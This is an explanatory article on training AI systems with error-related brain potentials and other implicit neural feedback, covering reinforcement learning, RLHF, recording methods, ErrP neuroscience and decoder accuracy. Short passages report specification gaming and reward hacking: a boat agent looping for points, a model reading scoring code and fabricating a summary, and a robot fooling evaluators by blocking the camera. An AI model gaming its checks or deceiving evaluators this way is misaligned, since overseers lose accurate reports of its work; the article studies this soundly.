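# Error-related brain activity and other implicit neural signals as reward or correction for AI systems

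## Background on reward, human feedback and brain recording

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity that follows an error, whether the person made the error, watched it happen or learned of it afterwards. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it. Researchers have used ErrPs and a few other brain signals, which a person can supply just by watching, as rewards and corrections for robot arms, game-playing agents and, since 2025, language and image models.

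Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, tried this with a real robot arm. A volunteer in an electrode cap sat two metres from the arm, behind a transparent panel marked with 13 positions 15 centimetres apart. The volunteer knew which position was the target, but the arm's controller had no information about it. Every few seconds the arm moved to point at a neighbouring position, sometimes in the wrong direction. A wrong move set off an ErrP within about half a second, without the volunteer pressing or saying anything. A decoder (a classifier trained on the same person's earlier recordings) then classified the signal from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the movement began as "error" or "no error". The controller received a reward of −1 for an error and +1 otherwise.

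### Learning from reward

Those two numbers are rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) describes three signals that pass between the learner, or agent, and its surroundings. The *state* is the agent's situation, here which of the 13 positions the arm points at. The *action* is what the agent does next, here a move left, right, up or down. The *reward* is the number the agent receives in return. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy collects the most reward over the long run.

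Iturrate and colleagues used one of the simplest algorithms for finding such a policy, Q-learning. The controller keeps a table with one value, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a, which estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action there. All the values start at zero, and after each move the controller adjusts one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

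Here r is the reward, s′ is the new position, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, which Iturrate and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, set to 0.4, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose the arm moves left from some position and the decoder detects an error. The entry for "left" at that position drops from 0 to −0.1. On its next visit the arm moves up, the decoder detects no error, and the entry for "up" rises to 0.1. A correct move into that position from a neighbouring one now raises that move's entry from 0 to 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.104, rather than 0.1, because the best move from the new position has a positive value. The arm began each run by moving at random and came to choose the moves with the highest values more often, though it still moved at random at least a fifth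 of the time.

The decoder was right about 74% of the time, so roughly one reward in four had the wrong sign. Such errors slow learning but don't stop it. If they are equally likely on good and bad moves, a good move receives an average reward of 0.74 − 0.26 = +0.48 and a bad one −0.48, and the difference becomes clear over repeated visits. In runs of 100 moves, the arm reached the target about 13 times, compared with about twice for random movement. It helped that the reward was *dense*, meaning that it came at nearly every step. A *sparse* reward would have come only when the arm reached the target, which would have given an arm moving at random only about two rewards per run to learn from.

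### Why people stand in for a reward function

An engineer who knew the target could have written the arm's reward in a line of code that gave +1 for a move toward the target and −1 for a move away from it. The reward for most jobs people want robots to do is harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function of a camera image would measure whether a table is clean.

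A reward function that is only nearly right is not good enough, because the agent maximises the reward as written, even where it differs from what the designer meant. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down to raise that face instead of stacking it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which the agent received points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and colliding with other boats. It scored about 20% higher than human players without having to finish the race.

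Newer and far more capable systems still do this. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, each with a flaw in the scoring. Every frontier model they tested, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, exploited the flaw at least some of the time in most of the settings. One model had to summarise several articles and found an empty file. It read the scoring code, saw that the code checked only the format, and made up a summary. In four pairs of open models, the version with extra reinforcement learning on reasoning gamed its task between 32% and 170% more often than the version without.

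One remedy is to let people judge the behaviour, since it is often easier to recognise a good result than to define one. The direct way to do so would be for a person to score every action, but Christiano and colleagues rule this out as far too expensive for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their alternative underlies what is now reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer. The agent then trains against the reward model, which can score every step with nobody watching. The link between choices and rewards is a formula:

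P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards, summed over each clip. If the sums are equal, each clip has a 50% probability of being preferred. If one sum is a point higher, that clip's probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the probabilities fit people's choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would make one answer in twenty wrong. By comparison, the robot arm's decoder was wrong about one time in four.

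The method needed human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make, while writing a reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Developers of language models have since adopted the approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. A language model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. People then compare its outputs, and these comparisons are used to train a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted reward. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model limits how much the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

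Human judgements are expensive and uneven in quality. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, and lists biases that pass from raters into models, such as a preference for long answers and flattery. Many teams therefore use judgements from other AI models, or automatic checks where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics. A brain signal would have to compete with these substitutes as well as with human raters. Like a rating, it would also miss errors that the person doesn't notice. In one OpenAI task, a robot learned to fool its evaluators by placing its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Their brain signals would not have corrected this, because they believed the grasp had succeeded.

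Ratings, comparisons and button presses are *explicit feedback*, meaning judgements that a person gives on purpose. *Implicit feedback* is information about a person's judgement taken from a reaction they did not intend as feedback, such as the ErrP.

### Recording the brain

Work on neural feedback mainly uses three recording methods, none of which requires surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage on the scalp. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, attribute this voltage to small electrical changes in nerve cells as they receive signals from other cells; many of these changes must coincide before an electrode can detect them. The other two methods measure changes in blood oxygen, since an active patch of brain receives more oxygen-rich blood than it uses. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) detects this surplus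 with light, because haemoglobin absorbs near-infrared light differently when it carries oxygen. A source shines light into the head, and a detector about three centimetres away picks up light that has scattered back from tissue as deep as roughly half that distance (Pinti, Tachtsidis and colleagues, 2018, *The present and future use of functional near‐infrared spectroscopy*). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a scanner to detect the same change through the blood's magnetic properties.

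Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) in medical research*, compare the methods, and the table below draws on their figures.

| | EEG | fNIRS | fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Electrical activity of nerve cells | Blood oxygen, by light | Blood oxygen, by magnetism |
| Time resolution | 1–10 milliseconds | 10–100 milliseconds, but the blood lags nerve activity by 1–2 seconds | 1–2 seconds, with a similar lag |
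| Spatial resolution | 1–2 centimetres, with poor accuracy about the source | 1–3 centimetres | 1–3 millimetres |
| Reach | Mainly the surface of the brain; deep signals arrive much weakened | Outer 1–2 centimetres | Whole brain |
| Movement | Head and muscle movement disturb it | Tolerates walking and talking | Slight head movement spoils it |
| Equipment | Cheap and fairly portable, with fiddly wiring | Wearable, low to medium cost | Fixed, very expensive, needs a shielded room |

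fNIRS is slower than its sampling rate suggests because it measures a blood response, which starts one to two seconds after an event and peaks at four to eight, according to *What we can and cannot (yet) do with functional near infrared spectroscopy*. The robot arm moved every 2.5 to 4 seconds, so it would have made one to three more moves before the response to the first one peaked, and the responses would have overlapped. The EEG signal needed was available within 800 milliseconds. EEG is therefore the natural choice for linking an error to a particular action, whereas fNIRS makes more sense for judging a whole stretch of behaviour. Functional MRI has the same delay as fNIRS and also confines the person to a scanner, which makes it a poor fit for everyday feedback.

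Wearable methods also have drawbacks. Eye movements and blinks contaminate EEG, so Iturrate and colleagues asked their volunteers to save them for rest periods. Training the decoder took about 25 minutes per person for each experiment. The editorial *Multimodal approaches to investigating neural dynamics in cognition and related clinical conditions* points out that skin colour and hair type can affect the accuracy of fNIRS. A system that relied on fNIRS might therefore work better for some people than for others.

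A brain-computer interface passes brain activity to a device. The user of an active interface produces the signal deliberately, for instance by imagining a hand movement to push a cursor left. A *passive brain-computer interface* reads activity that the user produces without intending to control anything. The review *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* describes Szafir and Mutlu's storytelling robot, which monitored students' EEG and spoke louder or made more eye contact when their attention dropped. These students remembered the story better than students whose robot did the same things at random moments.

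A signal is called "passive" because the person does not intend to send it, whatever their state of mind. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) warn against treating the user as a bystander, because the size of an ErrP varies with attention and engagement and tends to be smaller when people only monitor a device than when they control it. Someone who watches a machine for hours to provide training data will probably give a weaker signal than a volunteer in a short experiment.

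### The case for neural feedback

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list the attractions of the ErrP as a reward. It arises without any action or extra mental effort from the person, it can be present where a reward function is hard to define, and it is specific to the individual. *Evaluating robotic actions*, a study of robot-assisted surgery, adds a practical reason: surgeons are the people best placed to judge a surgical robot's movements, and they have little time to label them. For these attractions to add up to a case for training machines on brain signals, six things have to be true:

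1. The brain reacts reliably to errors, including errors that a machine makes.
2. Equipment can read the reaction, from one event at a time.
3. A learning system can use a signal that is often wrong.
4. The signal adds something to simply asking the person.
5. It expresses what the person values.
6. Collecting it is permissible.

It makes sense to test these premises one at a time and in this order, because success with one is easily mistaken for success with the next. The robot arm experiment is good evidence that brains react to a machine's errors, that a decoder can detect the reaction and that an algorithm can learn from it, at least for twelve able-bodied volunteers in their early twenties and a panel with 13 positions. The experiment doesn't show whether the signal adds anything to asking people directly, because Iturrate and colleagues compared the arm with random movement and not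 with an arm whose observer had a button to press. They also chose the targets themselves, so the ErrPs tracked a goal that the volunteers had accepted for the session, which is quite different from tracking what a person values. The volunteers had also given written consent to a study with ethical approval, so their situation differs from that of an employee whose company wants to record their brain at work.

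## What an error-related potential is and what sets it off

"Error-related potential" (ErrP) is an umbrella term for several brain responses with similar shapes, which makes it harder to test the premise that the brain reacts reliably to errors. To find these responses, researchers usually record EEG after many errors and many correct events, average each set so that unrelated activity cancels out, and subtract the correct average from the error average. Brain-computer interface researchers call whatever remains the ErrP. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues warn that some peaks in it may not be related to error processing.

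### Four kinds of error

The best-known response follows a person's own mistake. In the early 1990s, groups led by Falkenstein and Gehring asked volunteers to press buttons as fast as possible, so that they sometimes pressed the wrong one. The average EEG showed a dip after wrong presses, now called the error-related negativity (ERN). *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) reports that the dip begins as the muscles of the responding hand become active and peaks about 80 milliseconds later. A slower rise, the error positivity (Pe), often follows and seems to depend on the person noticing the mistake. The ERN also varies with the stakes, and Gehring found a larger one when the pay scheme rewarded accuracy over speed.

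A person can also learn of an error from feedback. Miltner, Braun and Coles asked volunteers to press a button when they thought one second had passed, and then told them whether they were close enough. The experimenters kept adjusting the tolerance so that half of the feedback was negative. San Martín (2012) recounts in *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning* that negative feedback set off a dip about 250 milliseconds later, whether the feedback was a sound, an image or a touch. This dip is called the feedback-related negativity (FRN). It can't be a by-product of a wrong movement, because the movement was already over.

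Other people's mistakes have a similar effect. Van Schie and colleagues had volunteers watch someone else do a speeded button task, and recorded a dip 252 milliseconds after the other person's wrong response. The robot arm experiment relied on this kind of response, with a machine in place of the other person. Finally, a response can occur when a machine misreads a command. Ferrez and Millán had volunteers use a keyboard to steer a cursor that the interface sometimes moved the opposite way, and these errors set off a sequence of four peaks.

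| What goes wrong | Main components | Typical timing | Place on the scalp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person makes a mistake | ERN, then Pe | ERN 50–100 ms after the response, Pe 200–500 ms | ERN front and centre, Pe centre and further back |
| Feedback reports a bad result | FRN, sometimes then a positive peak | 200–300 ms after the feedback | Front and centre |
| The person watches another person or a machine make a mistake | Observation ERN, sometimes then a positive peak | About 250–270 ms after the mistake, then 350–450 ms | Front and centre |
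| A machine misreads the person's command | Positive, negative, positive and negative peaks | About 200, 250, 320 and 450 ms after the machine's move | Front and centre |

These timings are only a guide. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues count seven types of ErrP, including separate ones for a movement that goes wrong and a missed goal. They could not work out which peaks to expect from each type, because laboratories reported different peaks even for similar tasks. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a more encouraging comparison, in which six people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm. Their ErrPs differed in timing across the three, but not in size or overall shape.

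Most evidence places the source of the ERN in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps turn intentions into actions. Estimates from scalp recordings point there, electrodes in the same region of monkeys' brains have picked up error signals, and fMRI shows more activity there when people make mistakes. However, the review *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring* cautions that other regions, including the motor cortex, may also contribute.

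### The dopamine theory

Holroyd and Coles proposed an explanation that connects these signals to reinforcement learning. They started from recordings that Schultz and colleagues had made of dopamine cells in monkeys. A monkey received a reward for pressing a lever when a light came on. At first the cells fired when the reward arrived. Once the monkey had learned the task, they fired at the light instead, and if the reward then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. The cells seemed to track the difference between what happened and what the monkey expected, which reinforcement learning expresses as a prediction error:

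δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the learner expects from state s onwards, and r, γ and s′ mean the same as before. The bracketed expression in the robot arm's Q-learning rule is a version of δ. A positive δ means that events are going better than expected, and a negative δ means they are going worse.

In Holroyd and Coles's theory, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, constantly predict how well things will turn out. When events go worse than predicted, dopamine cells fire less. Dopamine normally inhibits certain neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, so the drop makes them more active, and this activity appears at the scalp as an ERN. The anterior cingulate cortex also uses the dopamine signal to learn which of several competing brain systems should control movement.

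The theory also explains why the response comes at different times. It should appear as soon as the brain can tell that something has gone wrong. Someone who knows the right button can tell when they press the wrong one, while someone who is still guessing has to wait for the feedback. Holroyd and Coles tested this by having volunteers work out by trial and error which button went with each of six images, winning or losing a cent each time. Each block had 300 trials and a new set of images, so the volunteers repeatedly went from guessing to knowing. A computer model built on the theory accounted for much of the data.

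This theory appealed to people who wanted to train machines because, if it is right, the electrodes pick up a signal that the brain already uses to train itself. The signal distinguishes better from worse on any task the person understands, so it seems that an engineer only has to pass it on to the machine.

But even if the theory is right, the signal corresponds to δ and not to the reward r, so it depends on what the observer expected as well as on what the machine did. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and no later reward follows. Then δ is the outcome minus the expected chance of success. The table compares this with two simpler possibilities, that the brain responds to bad outcomes whatever the observer expected, or that it responds to surprise whether the outcome is good or bad.

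| Event | Expected chance of success | Badness alone | Reward prediction error | Surprise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected mistake | 90% | 1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected mistake | 10% | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected success | 90% | 0 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unexpected success | 10% | 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

In most ErrP experiments mistakes are fairly rare, so only the cases in the first and third rows occur. For these cases, all three accounts predict a strong response to mistakes and a weak one to successes. Distinguishing the accounts requires the cases in the other two rows.

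### An expected mistake

A person watching a robot that has just begun to learn will see it get most things wrong. If the brain responds only to the badness of an outcome, each mistake should set off a full response. On the other two accounts, the response should be weak because the observer expected the mistake.

Rarity is not the whole explanation. Chavarriaga and colleagues report experiments in which the machine was wrong 40% or 50% of the time. The ErrPs were smaller than in experiments with fewer errors but had a similar form. Pezzetta and colleagues showed people everyday actions in virtual reality. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* reports that wrong actions set off a larger observation ERN than correct ones, even when the wrong actions were more common. It also notes that people may expect everyday actions to succeed even after often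 seeing them fail, so the wrong actions may still have been unexpected. The same may be true of Miltner's 50% negative feedback, since people tend to be optimistic about their own performance.

Experiments that manipulate expectation directly give mixed results. In a gambling study, *Relative Changes from Prior Reward Contingencies Can Constrain Brain Correlates*, wins and losses produced clearly different responses when players expected to do well, but not when they expected to do badly. This is evidence against the idea that the response depends only on whether the outcome is bad. *It's not what you expect* (Highsmith, Wuensch and colleagues, 2016) had 18 students learn patterns instead of gambling, and found that their response to negative feedback did not depend on how likely they were to win. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of expectation.

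A larger experiment suggests that both factors matter. *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* found that the FRN was larger after "wrong" feedback than after "correct" feedback, and larger when the feedback was unexpected. The effect sizes (partial eta squared, the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for) were 0.58 for wrong against correct and 0.27 for unexpected against expected. Bellebaum and Daum (2008) likewise found a larger FRN for bad outcomes that were less likely.

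An expected mistake probably still sets off a response, but usually a weaker one. That would make it harder to train a machine from scratch, because the observer's signal would be weakest early on, when the machine makes the most mistakes.

### An unexpected success

Suppose the same robot suddenly succeeds after a string of failures. If the brain responds to bad outcomes or to reward prediction errors, its response to the success should look nothing like its response to an error. If it responds to surprise, the success could set off much the same signal as a mistake, and a decoder might penalize the robot for succeeding.

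Several experiments support the surprise account. According to *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, Ferdinand and colleagues found FRNs of similar size after unexpected good and unexpected bad feedback. In *Modulation of feedback-related negativity during trial-and-error exploration and encoding of behavioral shifts*, people searched for the correct option among five, and both positive and negative feedback produced an FRN that varied with expectation. *Electrophysiological correlates of prediction formation* reports that feedback contradicting a prediction enlarged the negativity, and that it made no difference whether the feedback concerned reward or punishment.

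Pain allows a particularly sharp test because its absence can be good news. Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013), in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*, used money in one session and painful shocks in another. The EEG showed the usual dip when an expected payment failed to arrive. It also dipped when an expected shock failed to arrive, even though being spared pain is better than expected. *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error* found the same pattern with money alone, where the response was more negative when either a win or a loss failed to arrive. On this view, the brain registers that there was less of something than expected, whether or not it was welcome.

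The matter isn't settled, however. In a comparable 2016 experiment by Heydari and Holroyd, people navigated a virtual maze for money or to avoid mild shocks, and the response did depend on whether outcomes were good or bad. *Mediofrontal event-related potentials in response to positive, negative and unsigned prediction errors* varied the value of outcomes while controlling for how striking they were, and found that the signal was sensitive to the value of better-than-expected outcomes between 275 and 310 milliseconds after feedback.

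Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the FRN. *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks* points out that studies averaging the voltage over a time window tend to find a signal that separates good outcomes from bad, while studies measuring from one peak to the next tend to find one that reflects expectation. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the experiment with the two effect sizes measured from peak to peak and still found the larger effect for "wrong" against "correct". San Martín describes a further problem with subtracting one average from another, which is that the difference between bad and good outcomes could come from a dip after bad ones, a rise after good ones, or both. Many researchers now favour the rise as the explanation and call it the reward positivity. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related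 behavior* reviews this shift and also describes the evidence linking the ERN to dopamine as mixed.

Hoy and colleagues (2021) offer what seems to me the best reconciliation, based on modelling people's expectations trial by trial.

 

The apparent good-or-bad signal in their data came from two overlapping responses, a frontal negativity after losses and a positivity further back on the head after wins. Each grew with the size of the surprise, and neither alone distinguished good outcomes from bad. If that is right, the negativity by itself is a poor indicator of whether an event was good, but a decoder that uses electrodes across the head might still distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Nearly all of these experiments gave people feedback on their own choices or outcomes, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to someone watching a machine.

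### Errors that people barely notice

The signal also depends on the size of the error and whether the person notices it. Liu, Iwane and colleagues, in José del R. Millán's group at the University of Texas at Austin, studied both in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (2026). Volunteers used a joystick to move a cursor in a straight line, and in half of the trials the program rotated the cursor's direction by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees midway. The Pe grew with the rotation, and for small rotations it was larger when people noticed the change. At 3 degrees it averaged 0.47 microvolts when they noticed and 0.12 when they didn't. At 6 degrees it averaged 1.46 and 0.43.

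The researchers then asked whether people could learn to notice more rotations by training on their own brain responses. Thirty-two volunteers trained for five days, 320 trials a day. After each trial, half said whether there had been a rotation and learned whether they were right. The other half gave no answer but saw whether there had been a rotation and whether a decoder had detected an ErrP, with a green circle if the two agreed and a cross if they didn't. The researchers told this half to look for a mental strategy that would produce the green circle. The table gives the share of rotations that each group noticed in comparable trials at the start of the day.

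| Rotation | Training | Day 1 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | Brain feedback | 31% | 53% |
| 3 degrees | Ordinary feedback | 50% | 37% |
| 6 degrees | Brain feedback | 72% | 90% |
| 6 degrees | Ordinary feedback | 69% | 77% |

With the 3-degree rotation, the brain-feedback group improved significantly faster, but it also started well behind, and its lead on the last day was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). With the 6-degree rotation, its lead on the last day was significant (p = 0.016), but the difference in learning rate was not. Each person's daily score was based on only eight trials per rotation size.

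It is less clear that the training worked by strengthening the Pe, although Millán said in a statement quoted by Fierce Biotech that the training helps "the brain amplify its own marker of conscious error detection". The Pe grew over the five days in the brain-feedback group, but at 6 degrees it also grew in the other group, and the groups did not differ significantly in Pe size at the start or the end. Liu and colleagues also did not test sham feedback, which would have looked the same but not depended on the person's brain activity, so the benefit might have come from the different form and timing of the feedback.

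The comparison between noticed and missed errors is probably the more important result for using ErrPs as rewards. The ordinary-feedback group missed about 63% of the 3-degree rotations over the whole experiment, even though their only task besides steering was to look for rotations.

### Watching a surgical robot

Another advantage of cursor tasks over real work is that the experimenter knows exactly when the error begins. *Evaluating robotic actions* describes an experiment without this advantage. Sixteen volunteers with no surgical experience each watched 1,000 clips, each 1.5 seconds long, of a robot arm pressing a rod against organs in a model torso. Lights marked the target and went out if the robot pressed the right place hard enough. The robot did well in 65% of the clips and badly in the rest, and the volunteers silently judged each one.

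The viewers' brains responded differently to good and bad actions, but without the typical observation ERN or the positivity that follows it. The differences began about 440 milliseconds after the clip started and lasted almost to the end of the two-second recording. They involved the left and right sides of the head in a pattern that earlier work had not reported. A decoder performed best on the last part of the recording, from 1,350 milliseconds on, where it ranked a bad clip above a good one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

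The researchers suggest that the task was demanding and that the volunteers had little personal stake in the result, both of which can weaken early error responses. Another likely reason is that the recordings were aligned to the start of each clip and not to the moment when the robot went wrong, so averaging would have blurred a brief response that came at a different point in each clip. Some of the difference in the late signal may reflect what the volunteers saw instead of what they thought of it, because the lights stayed on in bad clips and went out in good ones. And because the volunteers were told to judge every clip, the signal may reflect deliberate assessment more than the spontaneous reaction that makes ErrPs attractive.

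## From a brain recording to a reward

Averaging recordings of hundreds of events can show that the brain responds to errors, but a learning machine needs feedback on each action soon after it happens. This requires single-trial detection, which means deciding from the recording of a single event whether the error signal is present. Without averaging to cancel out the brain's unrelated activity, the decoder will often be wrong. Its error rate varies with the person, the task and the day.

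### The steps of decoding

*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) describes a decoder that ran live. Fifteen volunteers steered a robot arm toward a target by moving their right hand, which they couldn't see. In 30% of the trials, the arm stopped following the hand partway and rose five centimetres. If the decoder then detected an ErrP, the arm came back down and the volunteer regained control.

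Decoding starts with a marker that shows when the event happened. The software placed one when it triggered the error, but the arm took about 210 milliseconds to start rising. That delay was nearly half the length of the window the decoder would examine, so the researchers had to correct for it. Correct trials had no event to mark, so the researchers used an arbitrary moment one second after the start.

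The next step is to remove signals that don't come from the brain. Before the experiment, the volunteers moved their eyes on purpose while three extra electrodes recorded the movement. This showed the researchers how signals from eye movements spread across the scalp, so they could subtract them from the later recordings. *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* used a common alternative, independent component analysis, which splits the recording into sources so that researchers can delete those that look like eye or muscle activity. A filter then keeps only slow changes, here between 1 and 10 cycles per second, which removes much of the muscle activity because it is faster.

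In this experiment, filtering the signal live delayed it and changed its shape, so that a dip that normally comes before the main peak appeared after it. Researchers analysing a finished recording can keep the peaks in place by running the filter forwards and backwards, but a live decoder has only past samples. A decoder trained on recordings filtered in both directions would therefore be fitted to the wrong shape for live use.

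The researchers then took a window from 300 to 750 milliseconds after the error. With 61 electrodes and 500 samples a second, each window contains about 13,700 voltages. They had only 240 training trials per person, 72 of them with errors. A classifier with that many inputs and so few examples can easily find a rule that fits the training trials perfectly but fails on new ones. They cut the inputs to about 140 using principal component analysis, which replaces the voltages with a smaller set of combinations that keep nearly all the variation.

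The classifier itself was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and turns it into a probability:

score = w · x + b, where w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_error − μ_correct)

p = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

Here x is the list of inputs for one window, b is a constant, and μ_error and μ_correct are the average input lists for error and correct trials. Σ describes how the inputs vary together within each kind of trial. An input gets a large weight if it differs a lot between error and correct trials but varies little within each kind. With 140 inputs, Σ has nearly 10,000 separate entries, far too many to estimate well from 240 trials, so the researchers used shrinkage LDA, which pulls the estimate of Σ toward a simpler one. The output p is the estimated probability that the person perceived an error.

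More recent work often uses EEGNet, a small neural network in which some layers learn to filter for useful frequencies and others learn how to combine the electrodes. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, gave it two-second windows from 32 electrodes and used its output directly as p. In *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG*, a neural network reached 86% accuracy against 69% for LDA when both had the same inputs and training data from the same day. The researchers suggest that LDA may hold up better across days and people, so it isn't clear that networks are better.

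### How often the decoder is right

Plain accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. If a machine errs 20% of the time, a decoder that always outputs "no error" is 80% accurate. Researchers therefore tend to report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors detected and the share of correct actions recognised. That useless decoder has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

*Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* reports one of the best results, a mean balanced accuracy of 97.5% for eight people who felt a robot's errors by touch. In the main version of the experiment, they also responded by hand after noticing an error, so the decoder may have partly used activity related to the movement. Ordinary results are much lower. In *Single trial detection of error-related potentials in brain-machine interfaces*, Yasemin (2022) tested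 many combinations of processing steps and classifiers on 11 datasets, and their average scores ranged from about 58% to 73%. Shrinkage LDA was the most robust classifier. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task and on how clearly the error signal stood out in the recording, so a better algorithm can help only to a limited extent when an observer's response is weak.

All these figures are for decoders already trained on recordings from the same person. Collecting that training data usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, which Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024), in *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, call time-consuming and possibly too monotonous and tiring. They also list earlier attempts to skip this stage by training on other people's data. The table shows three, from groups led by Iturrate, Schönleitner and Lopes-Dias.

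| Group | Trained on the person | Trained on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Iturrate, 4 people | 76% | 70% |
| Schönleitner, 12 people | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Lopes-Dias, 15 people | 78.4% | 80.3% |

The Schönleitner and Lopes-Dias figures are balanced accuracies. Schönleitner's group recovered most of its loss, reaching 84.3%, by updating the general decoder with labelled trials from the new person, but a general decoder is meant to make collecting such trials unnecessary. When the group updated the decoder on its own predictions instead, accuracy fell to 68.5%. Lopes-Dias's group lost no accuracy on average because the general decoder worked less well for some people with clear signals but better for people with poor signals, whose own data had presumably been too noisy to learn from.

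Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis instead trained a classifier on simulated EEG from 15 simulated people, with 1,200 events each. Its balanced accuracy was between 62.7% and 72.9% on four test sets, which included real recordings. That is well below a good decoder trained on the user's own recordings, but it is a useful start for someone who has never worn an EEG cap. Transfer between people is difficult for other EEG signals too. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep learning methods, still describes it as a fundamental challenge.

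Decoders also lose accuracy between days. In the study of stroke patients, accuracy was around 90% when the training data came from the same day and significantly lower when it came from another day. A person whose signals were decoded accurately on one day did not reliably get the same result on the next, so one good calibration session is weak evidence that someone will be a good source of feedback.

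Decoders also lose accuracy when the task changes. Poole and Lee (2023), in *Error-related Potential Variability*, recorded nine people with a cheap four-electrode device while they watched and played two simple games. In one, a square moved toward a goal and went the wrong way 20% of the time. In the other, a circle had to dodge obstacles. Moving a decoder between tasks reduced balanced accuracy by at least 5 to 8 points, and sometimes considerably more. Errors were easier to detect when people played than when they watched, with a large difference in the obstacle game. Decoders trained on watching also worked better on playing than decoders trained on playing did on watching. Machine training needs people to watch, so a decoder calibrated while someone plays a quick game will probably do worse when it is used for training.

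One way to avoid calibration is to use what is known about the task. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe a system from Iturrate's group in which the person has one of a limited number of targets in mind. For each possible target, the system labels the cursor's past moves as right or wrong. The labels for the true target should match the brain signals best, so the system learns the target and the decoder together. On average, it reached more correct targets than a system that calibrated first (6.88 compared with 3.97), but also more wrong ones (1.50 compared with 0.10). It needs a complete list of the possible goals, which few real tasks have.

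### Movement without a clear beginning

When a cursor jumps every few seconds, the decoder only has to check the recording after each jump. A robot that moves smoothly can go wrong at any moment, so the decoder has to search the whole recording. Lopes-Dias and colleagues slid a window along the recording in steps of 18 milliseconds and raised an alarm whenever two windows in a row passed a threshold set for each person. The decoder detected 70% of the errors and raised no alarm in 86.8% of the correct trials.

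Those correct trials lasted only about two seconds each, so a false alarm in 13.2% of them means roughly one every 15 seconds of correct movement, or about 240 an hour. The researchers hid these alarms from the volunteers to avoid interrupting the experiment. They also scored the detection of real errors leniently, counting a detection at any time from the error to the end of the trial, although every volunteer's detections clustered within a second of the error.

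Even this robot failed abruptly, at a moment the researchers had chosen. Poole and Lee could label only the collisions in their obstacle game, but players often saw a collision coming, so the brain response may have come before the label. Players may also have noticed bad moves that never led to a collision, and the researchers had to label those stretches "no error". A decoder trained on such data learns partly from wrong labels, and scoring it against the same labels makes its accuracy hard to judge.

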